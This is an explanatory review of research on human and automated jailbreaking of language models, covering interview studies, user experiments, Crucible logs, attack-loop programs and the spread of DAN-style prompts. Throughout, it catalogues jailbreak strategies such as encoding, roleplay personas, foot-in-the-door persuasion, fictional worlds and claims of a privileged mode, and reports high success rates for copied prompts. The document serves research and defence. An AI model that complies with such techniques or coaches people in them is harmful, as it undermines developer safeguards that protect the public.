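# How people jailbreak language models: what interviews, user studies and logs show, and what automated attackers reproduce

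## Who attacks language models, and how researchers study them

Jailbreaking a language model means getting it to produce something that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The practice spread with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes how people posted many screenshots of successful jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, often within hours of a new release. Most of these attackers typed ordinary sentences rather than code, so people who had never hacked anything could take part.

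Some attackers are much better at jailbreaking than others, and there are three competing explanations. One is that jailbreaking is a craft, and people develop a feel for models with practice. Another is that success depends mostly on what the community shares, since anyone can copy a prompt or a trick once somebody has posted it. A third is that jailbreaking is a search through possible inputs, which a machine can do faster and for longer than a person. Judging between these explanations requires knowing who the attackers in each study were, what they were attacking, and how the researchers counted a success.

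### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage, it will continue harmful text about as readily as harmless text. Developers then train it further to follow users' requests but decline some of them. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and the training makes the answers they prefer more likely. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces jailbreaks to a conflict built into this training between satisfying the user and withholding what the developer's policy forbids. Attackers look for wording that leads the model to answer despite the policy.

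Developers add further layers of defence. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that reads the request or the answer and substitutes a stock refusal if it flags either. Outsiders often cannot tell which layer stopped a request, and Yu and colleagues treat the defences of commercial models as a black box.

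The word "jailbreak" comes from software, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device. Yu and colleagues define it for language models using a query *q* that the model refuses when sent alone and a prompt *p* that gives it a context. The jailbreak works if the model answers *p* + *q*. This definition fits the copy-and-paste prompts that circulated in 2023, but it fits less well when an attacker works over many turns of a conversation, because no single message is *p*.

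*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads on the user's behalf. According to the paper, jailbreaks mostly produce content that could harm the public, while injections leak a particular user's data, delete files or send unauthorised emails.

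Not everyone uses the terms this way. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) applies "prompt injection" to any technique that makes a model disregard its instructions, including text that the attacker types directly. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were more likely to call their activity prompt engineering, red-teaming or prompt injection than jailbreaking. This loose usage makes the evidence harder to interpret, because some of the best data on human attackers, such as the data from the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, concern prompt injection, and skill at prompt injection may not fully transfer to jailbreaking.

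### The people

Much of the research is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with its owner's consent or for the public benefit. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of red-teamers, including contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary end users.

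Hobbyists attack models without pay, out of curiosity, for fun, for status or because they are concerned about harm. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active voices in the online discussions and asked each of them for further names. The participants' job titles ranged from distinguished engineer and associate professor to artist and "inventory at a weed farm". "Hobbyist" describes the group loosely, because it included a penetration tester and a staff prompt engineer, but formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. All the participants said they meant no harm, though the researchers acknowledge that people would have been unlikely to admit otherwise. None of the interview studies recruited people who jailbreak models to commit crimes.

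Competition players attack targets set up for that purpose. On Crucible, a free site run by the security company Dreadnode, players solve puzzles by extracting a secret from a protected model or making it do something its instructions forbid. Mulla and colleagues analysed data from 1,674 Crucible players. Nasr and colleagues ran their own contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 players.

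Paid red-teamers are harder to reach because their employers keep the work confidential. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) recruited 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers and product managers. More than half had less than a year of experience in this work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the findings apply more to people who make red-teaming tools than to staff whose job is to attack products.

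Companies also hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Anthropic has used them to provoke harmful output from its models. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual red-teaming efforts and 190 works on automated methods. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the expertise required ranged from none to a professional licence. Organisers offered fixed payments or prize money, or appealed to participants to help with AI safety. "Human performance" in this field therefore covers a range of skill levels.

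The last group had no particular interest in jailbreaking until a researcher asked them to try. Yu and colleagues recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth, gave each a $15 gift card, and asked them all to get GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The study classed the 46 who rated themselves 5 or below as novices and the other 46 as experts, and let half of each group use ChatGPT for help. A self-rating of 6 is a low threshold for an expert compared with the people in the hobbyist interviews, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be subjective.

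### Automated attacks as a loop

An automated attack is a program that generates, scores and revises attack prompts without a person writing each one. Nasr and colleagues describe most such programs as repeating the same four steps. The program *proposes* candidate inputs, *scores* each one by how close it brought the target model to the forbidden behaviour, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* whatever it uses to produce the next batch.

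The versions differ mainly in how they produce new candidates:

- A gradient attack uses the target's internal numbers to calculate which small changes to the text would make the forbidden answer more likely.
- A reinforcement-learning attack rewards an attacker model for high-scoring prompts and adjusts that model's weights, so that it gets better at attacking.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidates, alters some of them, and retains the variants that score best.
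- An attacker-model attack has a ready-made language model read the target's last reply and rewrite the prompt accordingly, round after round.

In practice these overlap. The search program that Nasr and colleagues built also relies on a language model. In each round, the program gives this model a sample of earlier attempts, along with their scores and the target's responses, and the model writes eight new candidates. A second model, the critic, grades the results from 1 to 10. The program needs these grades because, with only a yes or no, every attempt before the first success would look equally bad and the search would amount to guessing.

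Gradient attacks need access to the target's parameters, which outsiders do not have for a closed commercial model. The other versions of the attack loop can work from the target's replies alone, as a person does. Nasr and colleagues describe human red-teaming as the same loop, in which people draft prompts, judge the replies, keep what looks promising and revise. Whether people or programs do each step better is still an open question.

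### What each method can show

Inie and colleagues interviewed attackers about their work. After the first interview, they decided that talking alone was too abstract, so they invited later participants to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. They wanted to capture tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully state as rules.

They analysed the recordings, 1,603 minutes in all, with grounded theory, a method that builds a theory out of interviews and does not start from a hypothesis. It goes in stages:

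1. In open coding the researchers attach short labels to every passage that seems to matter. Here they ended up with 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages.
2. In axial coding they gather the labels into categories (16 of them in this case) and work out how the categories relate, as causes, strategies, circumstances or consequences.
3. In selective coding they settle what the central phenomenon is and arrange the other categories around it.

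The researchers analyze interviews from the first one onward and use what they find to guide later ones. They stop recruiting at saturation, when further interviews no longer add to the categories or challenge them. Inie and colleagues also brought in one of their interviewees as a third coder for his knowledge of the societal side, which added expertise but may also have brought some of the community's view of itself into the analysis. The method shows the range of things people do but not how common each one is, and the researchers mostly decline to give counts.

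Interviews also capture only what people choose to say. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to limit idealised memories by reading each participant's published datasets and papers beforehand and asking about specific decisions in them. They acknowledge that watching people work could reveal more of the unspoken parts of the work. But companies and universities rarely allow observers, and observation would not have shown why someone picked one approach over another.

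Thematic analysis also works by coding, but it aims only to find recurring patterns. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues applied it to interview transcripts, and Yu and colleagues applied it to attacks. Yu's team recorded every prompt and reply with a timestamp, read the attempts independently, and revised a shared list of strategies until they agreed on it. These records show what people typed and in what order, but the analyst mostly has to guess the motive behind each move. Participants could leave comments in a survey afterwards.

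In a log study, researchers can cover many more attempts, but they don't talk to the attackers. Mulla and colleagues had 214,271 attempts from 400 days of Crucible, each with its time, text and outcome. The logs don't record what players thought, read or planned away from the site, or whether a person or a script sent each message. To infer the sender, the researchers counted more than 40 queries within a minute as automation and a session of ten or fewer as manual work, and used a trained classifier and then two language models to help sort the less obvious cases. They expect that this procedure mislabels some people as programs, but doubt that asking the users would have been more reliable. The attempts are also spread very unevenly across users. The median user made 18, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

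In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreak prompts that people post online. They grouped the prompts into families and followed them from one site to the next. Such a collection presumably over-represents prompts that worked for someone, because people have little reason to post their failures.

Competitions give many people the same target and usually check success automatically, so they are the most natural place to compare people with programs. But the rules affect how people play. In HackAPrompt, a global contest held in 2023, players had to make the model output the same phrase at nearly every level, and Inie and colleagues wonder whether this steered their strategies. Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks, so players who had already beaten a challenge had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

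### Two meanings of attack success rate

Those extra submissions affect the attack success rate, the figure that most studies report. The *per-attempt* rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the *per-scenario* rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose a contest has ten scenarios and players make 100 attempts at each. In nine scenarios exactly one attempt succeeds, and in the tenth none do. The success rate is 0.9% per attempt (9 of 1,000) but 90% per scenario (9 of 10). Both rates are accurate, so a company could advertise the lower one while its critics cite the higher one.

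Persistence drives the two apart. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2% and *n* at 50 this comes to about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and some targets almost never give way, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, the Crucible data have this shape: 1.97% of single queries succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. (The unit in the second figure is one user's effort at one challenge, which is narrower than a scenario open to everybody.)

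Nasr and colleagues use both measures. For individual challenges, they report the share of submissions that succeeded, which beginners and repeated near-identical submissions can lower. When they compare people with their search program, they count a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, which pools everyone's attempts. Yu and colleagues had people grade the replies for detail rather than simply counting successes, then took each participant's best grade and the sum of all the grades.

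The main studies, in order of year, are these:

| Year | Study | Participants | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Inie and colleagues | 28 people active in online jailbreaking | Video interviews, with live demonstrations | Grounded theory |
| 2023 | Shen and colleagues | People who posted jailbreak prompts online | The posted prompts | Grouping prompts into families and tracing them across sites |
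| 2024 | Yu and colleagues | 92 recruits, half of them self-rated novices | Recorded sessions against GPT-3.5; 448 prompts from online sources | Experiment, graded replies, thematic analysis |
| 2025 | Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 Crucible users | 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges | Log study |
| 2025 | Ren and colleagues | 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China | Semi-structured interviews | Qualitative analysis |
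| 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 contest players | Human and automated attacks on defended models | Competition; gradient, reinforcement-learning and search attacks |
| 2026 | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 practitioners who build or reuse attack datasets | Semi-structured interviews | Thematic analysis |
| 2026 | Feffer and colleagues | No new participants | 228 earlier works; 22,500 simulated attacks | Review; simulation with an attacker model |

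## The view that jailbreaking is a craft learned by practice

On the craft view, people learn to jailbreak models the way they learn to cook or negotiate, by trying things, watching what happens, and slowly developing a feel for how a model will react. They could not write down most of what they learn as rules for another person or a program to follow.

The most detailed evidence comes from Inie and colleagues' interviews with 28 early jailbreakers. The researchers explained the aims of the study only at the end of each interview. They used the recordings to define the activity, describe the participants' motives and catalogue their strategies. In their paper, "many" participants means between 7 and 13, and "most" means more than 14.

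### What the activity involves

Participants had no agreed name for what they did. They offered at least 25 terms, from "adversarial prompting" to "scrying". One answered with an artwork, in which a figure with a skull-like face conjures shapes on a wall while smoking a cigarette. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" (an LLM is a large language model) and gave it five characteristics:

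- People are looking for a limit. They want output that the model's creators did not want it to give.
- They mean no harm, by their own account.
- They write their prompts by hand.
- They work as a loose team and borrow ideas from one another.
- They have an "alchemist mindset". They mix ingredients and see what comes out, without claiming to know why a mixture works.

Everyone in the study also used models for purposes other than attacking them, such as learning the vocabulary of a new subject, playing games and, in one case, finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. The researchers mostly left these ordinary uses out of the analysis, but they point out that every exchange adds to a person's experience of the model, which would make harmless use a form of practice too.

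The alchemist mindset is the least obvious of the five. Six participants called the activity prompt engineering, the most common name for it, but "engineering" suggests a plan, and most of the 28 did not feel they were following one. One compared the activity to hacking at something with a machete. Another liked to call prompts spells and models demons, because the joke reminded him that he did not understand what he was working with. He also rejected the idea of a toolbox, since people know what a tool does before they pick it up, and preferred to think of a pile of powders and potions. In *LLM red teamers*, an article for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) quotes Inie as saying that the more senior interviewees were more likely to talk about magic.

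This evidence fits the craft view poorly. If experienced jailbreakers really are just trying things to see what works, they are doing trial and error, and a program can make more attempts. But people can have a skill long before they have a theory of it. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. If experienced jailbreakers make better first guesses than someone choosing at random, that would support the craft view, but the interviews cannot show whether they do.

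### Why people put in the hours

Most participants attacked models in their own time and for the sake of doing it. Curiosity was a common reason. One participant described a "trance state of trial and error" in which he would lose an hour or two on something he had not meant to try. Most were also having fun. One wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a character called Drax. He instead got a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, which he liked better than a fight.

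Many also worried about harm. One participant wanted the public to see that a model's protections fail as soon as a clever opponent attacks them, so that nobody would believe the companies had the technology under control. Several doubted that rude or offensive output, which got the most press attention, was the most harmful kind. The dangers they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and attacks on any system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

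External rewards played a smaller part. Some participants worked on professional red teams, one hoped to be hired for such work, and others enjoyed the attention. One person's request for a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people on Twitter.

The researchers separate these motives from goals, the concrete things people try to achieve. Some people made a game of it, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted material to post online, or wanted to find a security hole or a bias. Goals mattered because they helped people come up with ideas. One participant said he was full of ideas once he had something specific to aim at.

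Enjoyment helps explain how a craft could develop so quickly. People who find an activity absorbing will do a lot of it unpaid, and a chatbot gives them feedback within seconds. But these participants were unusual. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 adults in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Over a quarter said they had tried to make one produce something it had refused, 114 of them once and 117 several times. They cited entertainment, testing the limits, and wanting a particular piece of information about equally often. Inie and colleagues do not list the last of these among their hobbyists' motives.

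Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include any attempt to get round a refusal. One of their respondents was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent question. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often describe this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". People like these have little reason to practise, so the interview findings about craft apply to a small group of enthusiasts, who are far outnumbered by occasional jailbreakers.

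### How jailbreakers picture the model

Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors that participants used, because a metaphor can influence how someone reasons about a problem and which solutions they think of. They sorted these into eight pictures of the model. Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object they could push in some direction or back into a corner. Others spoke of steering a vehicle, bending a material, invoking a deity or forcing a servant to obey. Two people said the model's makers had "baked" morals into it.

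The paper's title comes from one of these conversations. The participant who liked to talk about spells said that he summoned something by setting the scene in his opening prompts, then willed it to do what he wanted.

The remaining metaphor is a landscape. One participant talked about gradient descent, a standard machine learning method that finds a low point by repeatedly stepping downhill, and about not getting stuck on a minor peak when there is a higher one elsewhere. He was using the vocabulary of automated search to describe his own manual work, so at least one hobbyist saw jailbreaking as a search and his skill as a way of searching well.

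The interviews do not show that these pictures affect what people do. Plausibly, someone who imagines a fortress will look for gaps and someone who imagines a servant will give orders, but the researchers did not compare the techniques the two groups chose. The researchers also came up with the eight headings themselves, while participants supplied only the phrases.

### Five families of strategy

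The researchers built their catalogue by reviewing 190 passages they had labelled "strategy" and 134 they had labelled "tool". They define a technique as something concrete an attacker can try, and a strategy as the broader approach behind it. Most technique names come from participants, while the researchers named the strategies and grouped them into five categories.

| Category | Strategies | Number of techniques | Reasoning |
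|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | 15 | The model reacts to the form of a text as well as its meaning |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 | Moves that work on people may work on a model |
| Possible worlds | Emulation; world-building | 3 | A rule may not apply in a world with different ethics or physics |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | 7 | The model has learned the conventions of existing genres and characters |
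| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 | The attacker can exploit how the model runs, including its randomness |

Language strategies change how a request looks. Attackers may write it in computer code or encode it, on the theory that a restriction on plain English requests may not hold for other forms. Prompt injection is a language strategy because it tends to need very specific wording. It relies on the model receiving the developer's instructions and the user's text together, with no reliable way to mark one of them as untrusted. Stylising means adjusting tone, spelling or layout. One participant wrote to models as a professor would write to a student, because careful questions on the internet tend to get careful answers and a model trained on the internet might have learned this pattern.

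Attackers who use rhetorical strategies treat the model much as they would treat a person. They distract it with another task, or use the foot-in-the-door technique, starting with a small request and asking for slightly more each time. Socratic questioning is used instead to expose bias. The attacker poses as a naive questioner, refers to groups of people only indirectly, and looks for assumptions in the answers.

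In the possible-worlds category, the attacker describes a setting with its own rules, such as an imaginary computer or a situation in which the forbidden act would be the right thing to do. One enthusiast for imaginary computers said they were better than real ones because, if something broke, he could just tell the model it was working. In fictionalising, which is less ambitious, the attacker borrows an existing genre or character, gives the model a persona or claims one, or turns a story already under way towards a different end.

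Stratagems depend on knowing something about how models and their interfaces work. A model's output is usually somewhat random, so a prompt that fails once can succeed the next time, and some interfaces let users increase the randomness. Attackers can also start a new chat or ask the model for suggestions.

The list of 35 techniques contains only 34 different ones, because text markers that signal the end of an input appear under two strategies. The techniques also overlap, since an attacker who invents a scenario will often give the model a persona to go with it. Inie and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete outside their own interviews, and it does not show how often people used each technique or how often it worked.

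The catalogue also suggests that the skill is not entirely tacit. The researchers asked people what they did, watched some of them do it, and wrote down a list of techniques that anyone can read. Any tacit part must lie in choosing between the techniques, combining them, and knowing when to give one up.

### Wicked problems and thinking while doing

Inie and colleagues explain this remaining skill with two older ideas. One is the "wicked problem", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for problems that resist a tidy solution. The researchers see four of its features in jailbreaking:

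- It has no clear stopping point. Attackers stop when they think the output is good enough.
- Each solution is a one-off, because the next task has a different goal or a different model.
- Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
- Every problem is a symptom of another one. A successful prompt injection, for example, is a symptom of the model's inability to tell trusted text from untrusted text.

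Participants said intuition and experience were essential for jailbreaking. One said much of his skill was making snap judgements about which techniques would work.

The comparison with wicked problems is partly strained, because a jailbreaker can usually start again in a new chat and lose only time, while a city cannot undo a motorway. Jailbreaking also lacks a clear stopping point largely because hobbyists set their own tasks. In a contest like Crucible, the organisers choose the target and a program checks whether the player has the secret, so everyone knows when the problem is solved. Jailbreaking most resembles a wicked problem when people work out what they want as they go along, and much less so once somebody fixes the goal. A fixed goal matters for automation because a program needs something to score its attempts against.

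The other idea is "reflection-in-action", which comes from Donald Schön's work on how professionals think. Schön had noticed that skilled people often do not plan first and act afterwards. When they meet a case that seems unique, they experiment on it, and each experiment does three jobs at once. Applied to jailbreaking, it goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker has a hunch about why the model refused and sends a message that ought to work if the hunch is right.
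2. The reply shows the attacker something new about the model (exploration), whether the message brought the goal any closer (a test of the move), and whether the hunch still looks plausible (a test of a hypothesis).
3. The attacker changes the next message, the hunch or sometimes the goal. The man who asked for a fight and was delighted with a hug had changed his goal.

One participant tested his hypotheses deliberately. He wrote a system prompt that contained an answer and told the model never to reveal it, then tried to get the answer out. Because he knew both the instructions and the answer, which attackers of commercial chatbots rarely do, he could tell a real leak from an answer the model had made up and see how much weight the model gave to each instruction.

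In *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, NVIDIA, the chip company that employs study co-author Derczynski, describes more specifically what intuition might consist of. According to NVIDIA, red-teamers can sense when a model is about to refuse and back off before it does, or sense when it is close to complying and keep pressing with small variations. What they learn becomes partly conscious expertise and partly intuition.

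The interviews by Inie and colleagues are good evidence that jailbreakers feel they have intuition, but much weaker evidence that the intuition is accurate or that practice produced it. The researchers interviewed only people who were already active, over just two months, so they could not watch anyone improve. They also did not test the intuition, for example by showing experienced and inexperienced people the first half of a conversation and asking them to predict the rest.

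### Fragile prompts and durable strategies

Participants agreed that a prompt that works today may not work tomorrow. Developers could read the same public posts as everyone else, and interviewees saw attacks stop working from one week to the next during the study. One said that the classic form of prompt injection did not seem to work at all on Anthropic's model, and thought the technique might have been useful only from early to late 2022.

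Techniques go out of date sooner than strategies because they depend on details that a developer can target. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse a famous persona that everyone uses. Preventing the use of fiction in general is harder, since many users have legitimate reasons to ask for stories. One participant expected that attacks exploiting real uncertainty about what is appropriate would keep working longer than attacks that simply tell the model to ignore its instructions.

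The authors use this distinction to answer the criticism that the study is out of date. They accept that many of the demonstrations no longer work, but say they set out to record how skilled people think and make sense of a model. Inie told Dolan that people's strategies and rationales usually transfer much better than individual attacks. In her view, the theory had "held well" by the time the paper came out in January 2025, two years after the interviews.

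As support, the paper cites later classifications of jailbreaks, most of whose categories overlap with its own. Yu and colleagues also found roleplay, for instance, and other researchers independently identified persuasion. This overlap supports the categories, but researchers can keep using a category after the attacks in it have stopped working, and broad headings such as "language" would fit almost any attack. The paper does not test whether the strategies themselves last, which would require trying new examples of each one on later models and recording how often they succeed.

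Ways of thinking can also go out of date. The professor's tone made sense on the theory that a model continues text as the internet would. That theory fits GPT-3, which some participants were still using, better than a model with years of additional training in following instructions and refusing some of them. The habit of forming a hunch and testing it would probably still be useful after such a change, though the particular hunches might not be.

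The age of the models causes another problem, which the reply about thinking does not address. When an interviewer asked a professional red-teamer whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he said yes, and could not think of a time when his team had failed. If nearly every model can be broken, success is weak evidence of skill. Differences in skill are easier to see on harder targets, where some people succeed and others fail.

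### Does automation lose part of the craft?

Inie and colleagues argue that prompting depends on tacit knowledge and experience, so reducing red-teaming to an automated process would lose parts of the craft. They add that safety involves more than benchmark scores, citing Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black Nazis in 2024 after an attempt to make its images more diverse.

Their data cannot establish this, because they set out to study people who wrote prompts by hand, recruited such people, and then listed "manual" as a defining characteristic of the activity. One interviewee did make the same distinction and kept the term "AI red teaming" for manual work, but that is a choice of terminology and leaves open whether a program would do the job worse. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare people and programs attacking the same targets, and they observed no automated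 attacker. The Gemini example shows a crude fix for bias going wrong, which is a good reason to distrust crude fixes, but it didn't involve an automated attack either.

Some of what participants did by hand was fairly mechanical. One described making a grid, with attack approaches along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, and working through the combinations. A script could fill in that grid, try synonyms, switch encodings or request the same answer a hundred times. Even persuasion, which looks more human, has been automated. Inie and colleagues cite a program that Zeng and colleagues built from a catalogue of persuasion techniques, which beat attack methods that relied on algorithms alone.

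NVIDIA makes a better case for keeping people involved. Once somebody finds a weakness, the company stores it and tests other models for it automatically with garak, a free program that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. But a developer can patch a model against every prompt in a public test, so a perfect score does not prove that the model is secure. Finding new weaknesses takes somebody who interacts closely with the model. NVIDIA therefore uses automation mainly as a source of ideas for its human red-teamers. It has an interest in both sides of this argument, since it employs human red teams and makes testing tools and protective software.

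This is a convincing criticism of programs that replay old attacks, but a weaker one of programs that write new prompts and revise them according to the replies, like the search that Nasr and colleagues built. A defender of the craft view would have to say what such a program still lacks. The most promising answer in the interviews is the freedom to change the question, as people do when an unexpected reply interests them more than what they asked for. Inie does not think automation is hopeless. She told Dolan that people would be working out how to automate attacks for years to come, and hoped the study would speed them up.

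### People with little or no practice

The 28 participants were people who posted in public and agreed to talk, so the sample leaves out anyone who worked in private or tried a few times and gave up. One of the paper's three authors was also a participant, according to the acknowledgements. Twenty-four of the 28 described themselves as male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. They suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, and leave the idea for others to test. The imbalance was smaller in Grosse and Ebert's UK survey, where women made up 42% of the regular users and 26% of those who had tried to get round a refusal.

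Later interviews partly revise the picture of the alchemist. Some of the dataset builders whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed saw the work as open-ended exploration, while others treated it as a classification task, depending on their academic background. The same interviews also lend the craft view some support, because they suggest that attacking models is more social and conversational than these practitioners tend to expect, and that risks emerge over several turns as well as from single prompts. Neither this study nor Ren and colleagues' study of how organisations run red teams went back to the hobbyists to see how their methods had changed.

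People without practice at jailbreaking often succeed, which is evidence against the view that practice matters. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) had 20 people from stereotyped groups try to provoke harmful output from a model. Each person spent about 45 minutes, and 52 of their 82 combined attempts succeeded. Their prompts averaged only 17 words, but they typically needed several turns and rated the effort as high. Stereotypes may be easier to provoke than output that developers guard more closely, so the success rate would not carry over to every target. The participants also had relevant experience, though of prejudice rather than of language models.

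People who organise red-teaming exercises seem to value subject knowledge. In the review by Feffer and colleagues, nine of the manual efforts used subject experts and four used red-teaming experts. An organiser who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may learn more from a doctor than from a skilled jailbreaker.

Yu and colleagues' study allows a more direct comparison because its self-rated novices and experts attacked the same model. Participants who claimed more knowledge of jailbreaking tended to do better, as the craft view predicts. Some of the novices began naively. Nine of the 46 simply asked for help with the unethical task, and the model refused. But novices also came up with many of the known strategies on their own, including disguising their purpose, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. They may have drawn these ideas from ordinary life,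 where everyone gets some practice in persuading people and making excuses. Inie made a point similar to Dolan's, saying that anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language could hack these models. She compared it to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving access.

The experts' advantage may have come from reading other people's jailbreaks rather than from practice. Yu and colleagues noticed that some participants reused keywords and persona names from jailbreaks already in circulation, and they suspect that novices wrote more varied prompts because they had seen fewer existing jailbreaks. Someone who rates their own knowledge highly may have spent months practicing on models, or may just have read more of what other people posted.

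## The view that the advantage lies in what the community shares

The experts in Yu and colleagues' experiment may have done better because they had read other people's jailbreaks. On the community view, this kind of knowledge is most of what separates good jailbreakers from bad ones. A few people find a jailbreak that works and share it, and everyone else copies or adapts it, so someone who seems gifted may just have better access to what others have found.

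The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed partly fit this description. They swapped ideas in group chats and credited other people for techniques they used. The credit is fairly believable, since people have more reason to exaggerate their originality than to play it down. They also kept poor records, and someone who forgets a technique they didn't write down can most easily find it in other people's posts. But earlier participants had suggested later ones, so many of them may have known one another, and sharing may be more common in this group than among jailbreakers in general.

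Posted prompts are a better way to check how far sharing goes, because most have a date and an account name attached.

### Prompts in circulation

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that, for some users, getting round ChatGPT's restrictions felt like playing a game. Players who get stuck can look up a walkthrough, and jailbreakers soon had many places to look up prompts. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen's team collected prompts from 14 such places: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invitation link), three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets.

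The collection runs from December 2022 to December 2023 and contains 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 are jailbreaks. The researchers mostly relied on users to identify these, counting a prompt as a jailbreak if someone had tagged it as one or posted it somewhere dedicated to jailbreaking. Three people then independently labeled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

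Only 803 accounts had posted a jailbreak, and 632 of those had done so just once. Twenty-eight accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Together they posted about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection if none overlap. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

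These numbers look like what the community view predicts, with a few dedicated contributors and a crowd of occasional ones. The crowd is probably much larger than 803, because people who copy a prompt without posting don't show up in the data. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts there had posted a jailbreak that ended up in the collection. However, people can post prompts they didn't invent, so a prolific poster may just be a diligent collector, while someone who posted once may have had an original idea.

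To see how prompts descended from one another, Shen and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each one into every other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used a clustering algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "jailbreak communities", although the members are texts, not people. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small groups, on two sources over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger group, on seven sources over 208 days.

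The researchers think this difference may come from effectiveness, with people reposting and adapting prompts that work while the rest disappear. This is plausible, because comments under posted jailbreaks were often about whether they worked, and one of the websites let users vote on them. But people also repost things because they are famous or funny. A group's lifespan is the time between its first and last posts, so it measures how long people shared the prompts, which may be longer than the prompts worked.

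The oldest of the large groups grew out of a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. It first appears in the data on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later people were posting variants in other forums and on Discord, and stopped in October. A second group, which started in February, added other techniques, such as claims that the model was running in a special mode with more privileges. Its prompts were more than twice as long as those in the DAN group.

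The places where people shared prompts also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September onwards, more than 75% were on websites, especially FlowGPT, where people upload prompts for others to use. The researchers suggest that users had begun to publish a jailbreak together with a model to run it on, as a kind of service. Others can then use the jailbreak without copying and pasting it.

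Some users didn't want their prompts to spread. Prompts usually reached the websites about 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, but one group took 109 days to get there from Discord and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found people asking each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

### How well copying worked in 2023

Shared prompts would give people an advantage only if they worked for someone other than their author. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred its models from answering. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which made 107,250 queries, and tested six models. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered the question instead of refusing or describing the topic in general terms.

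On GPT-3.5, the copied prompts succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on average, and the best one in 99.8%. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other companies' models too, so one person's discovery could help someone attacking a different model.

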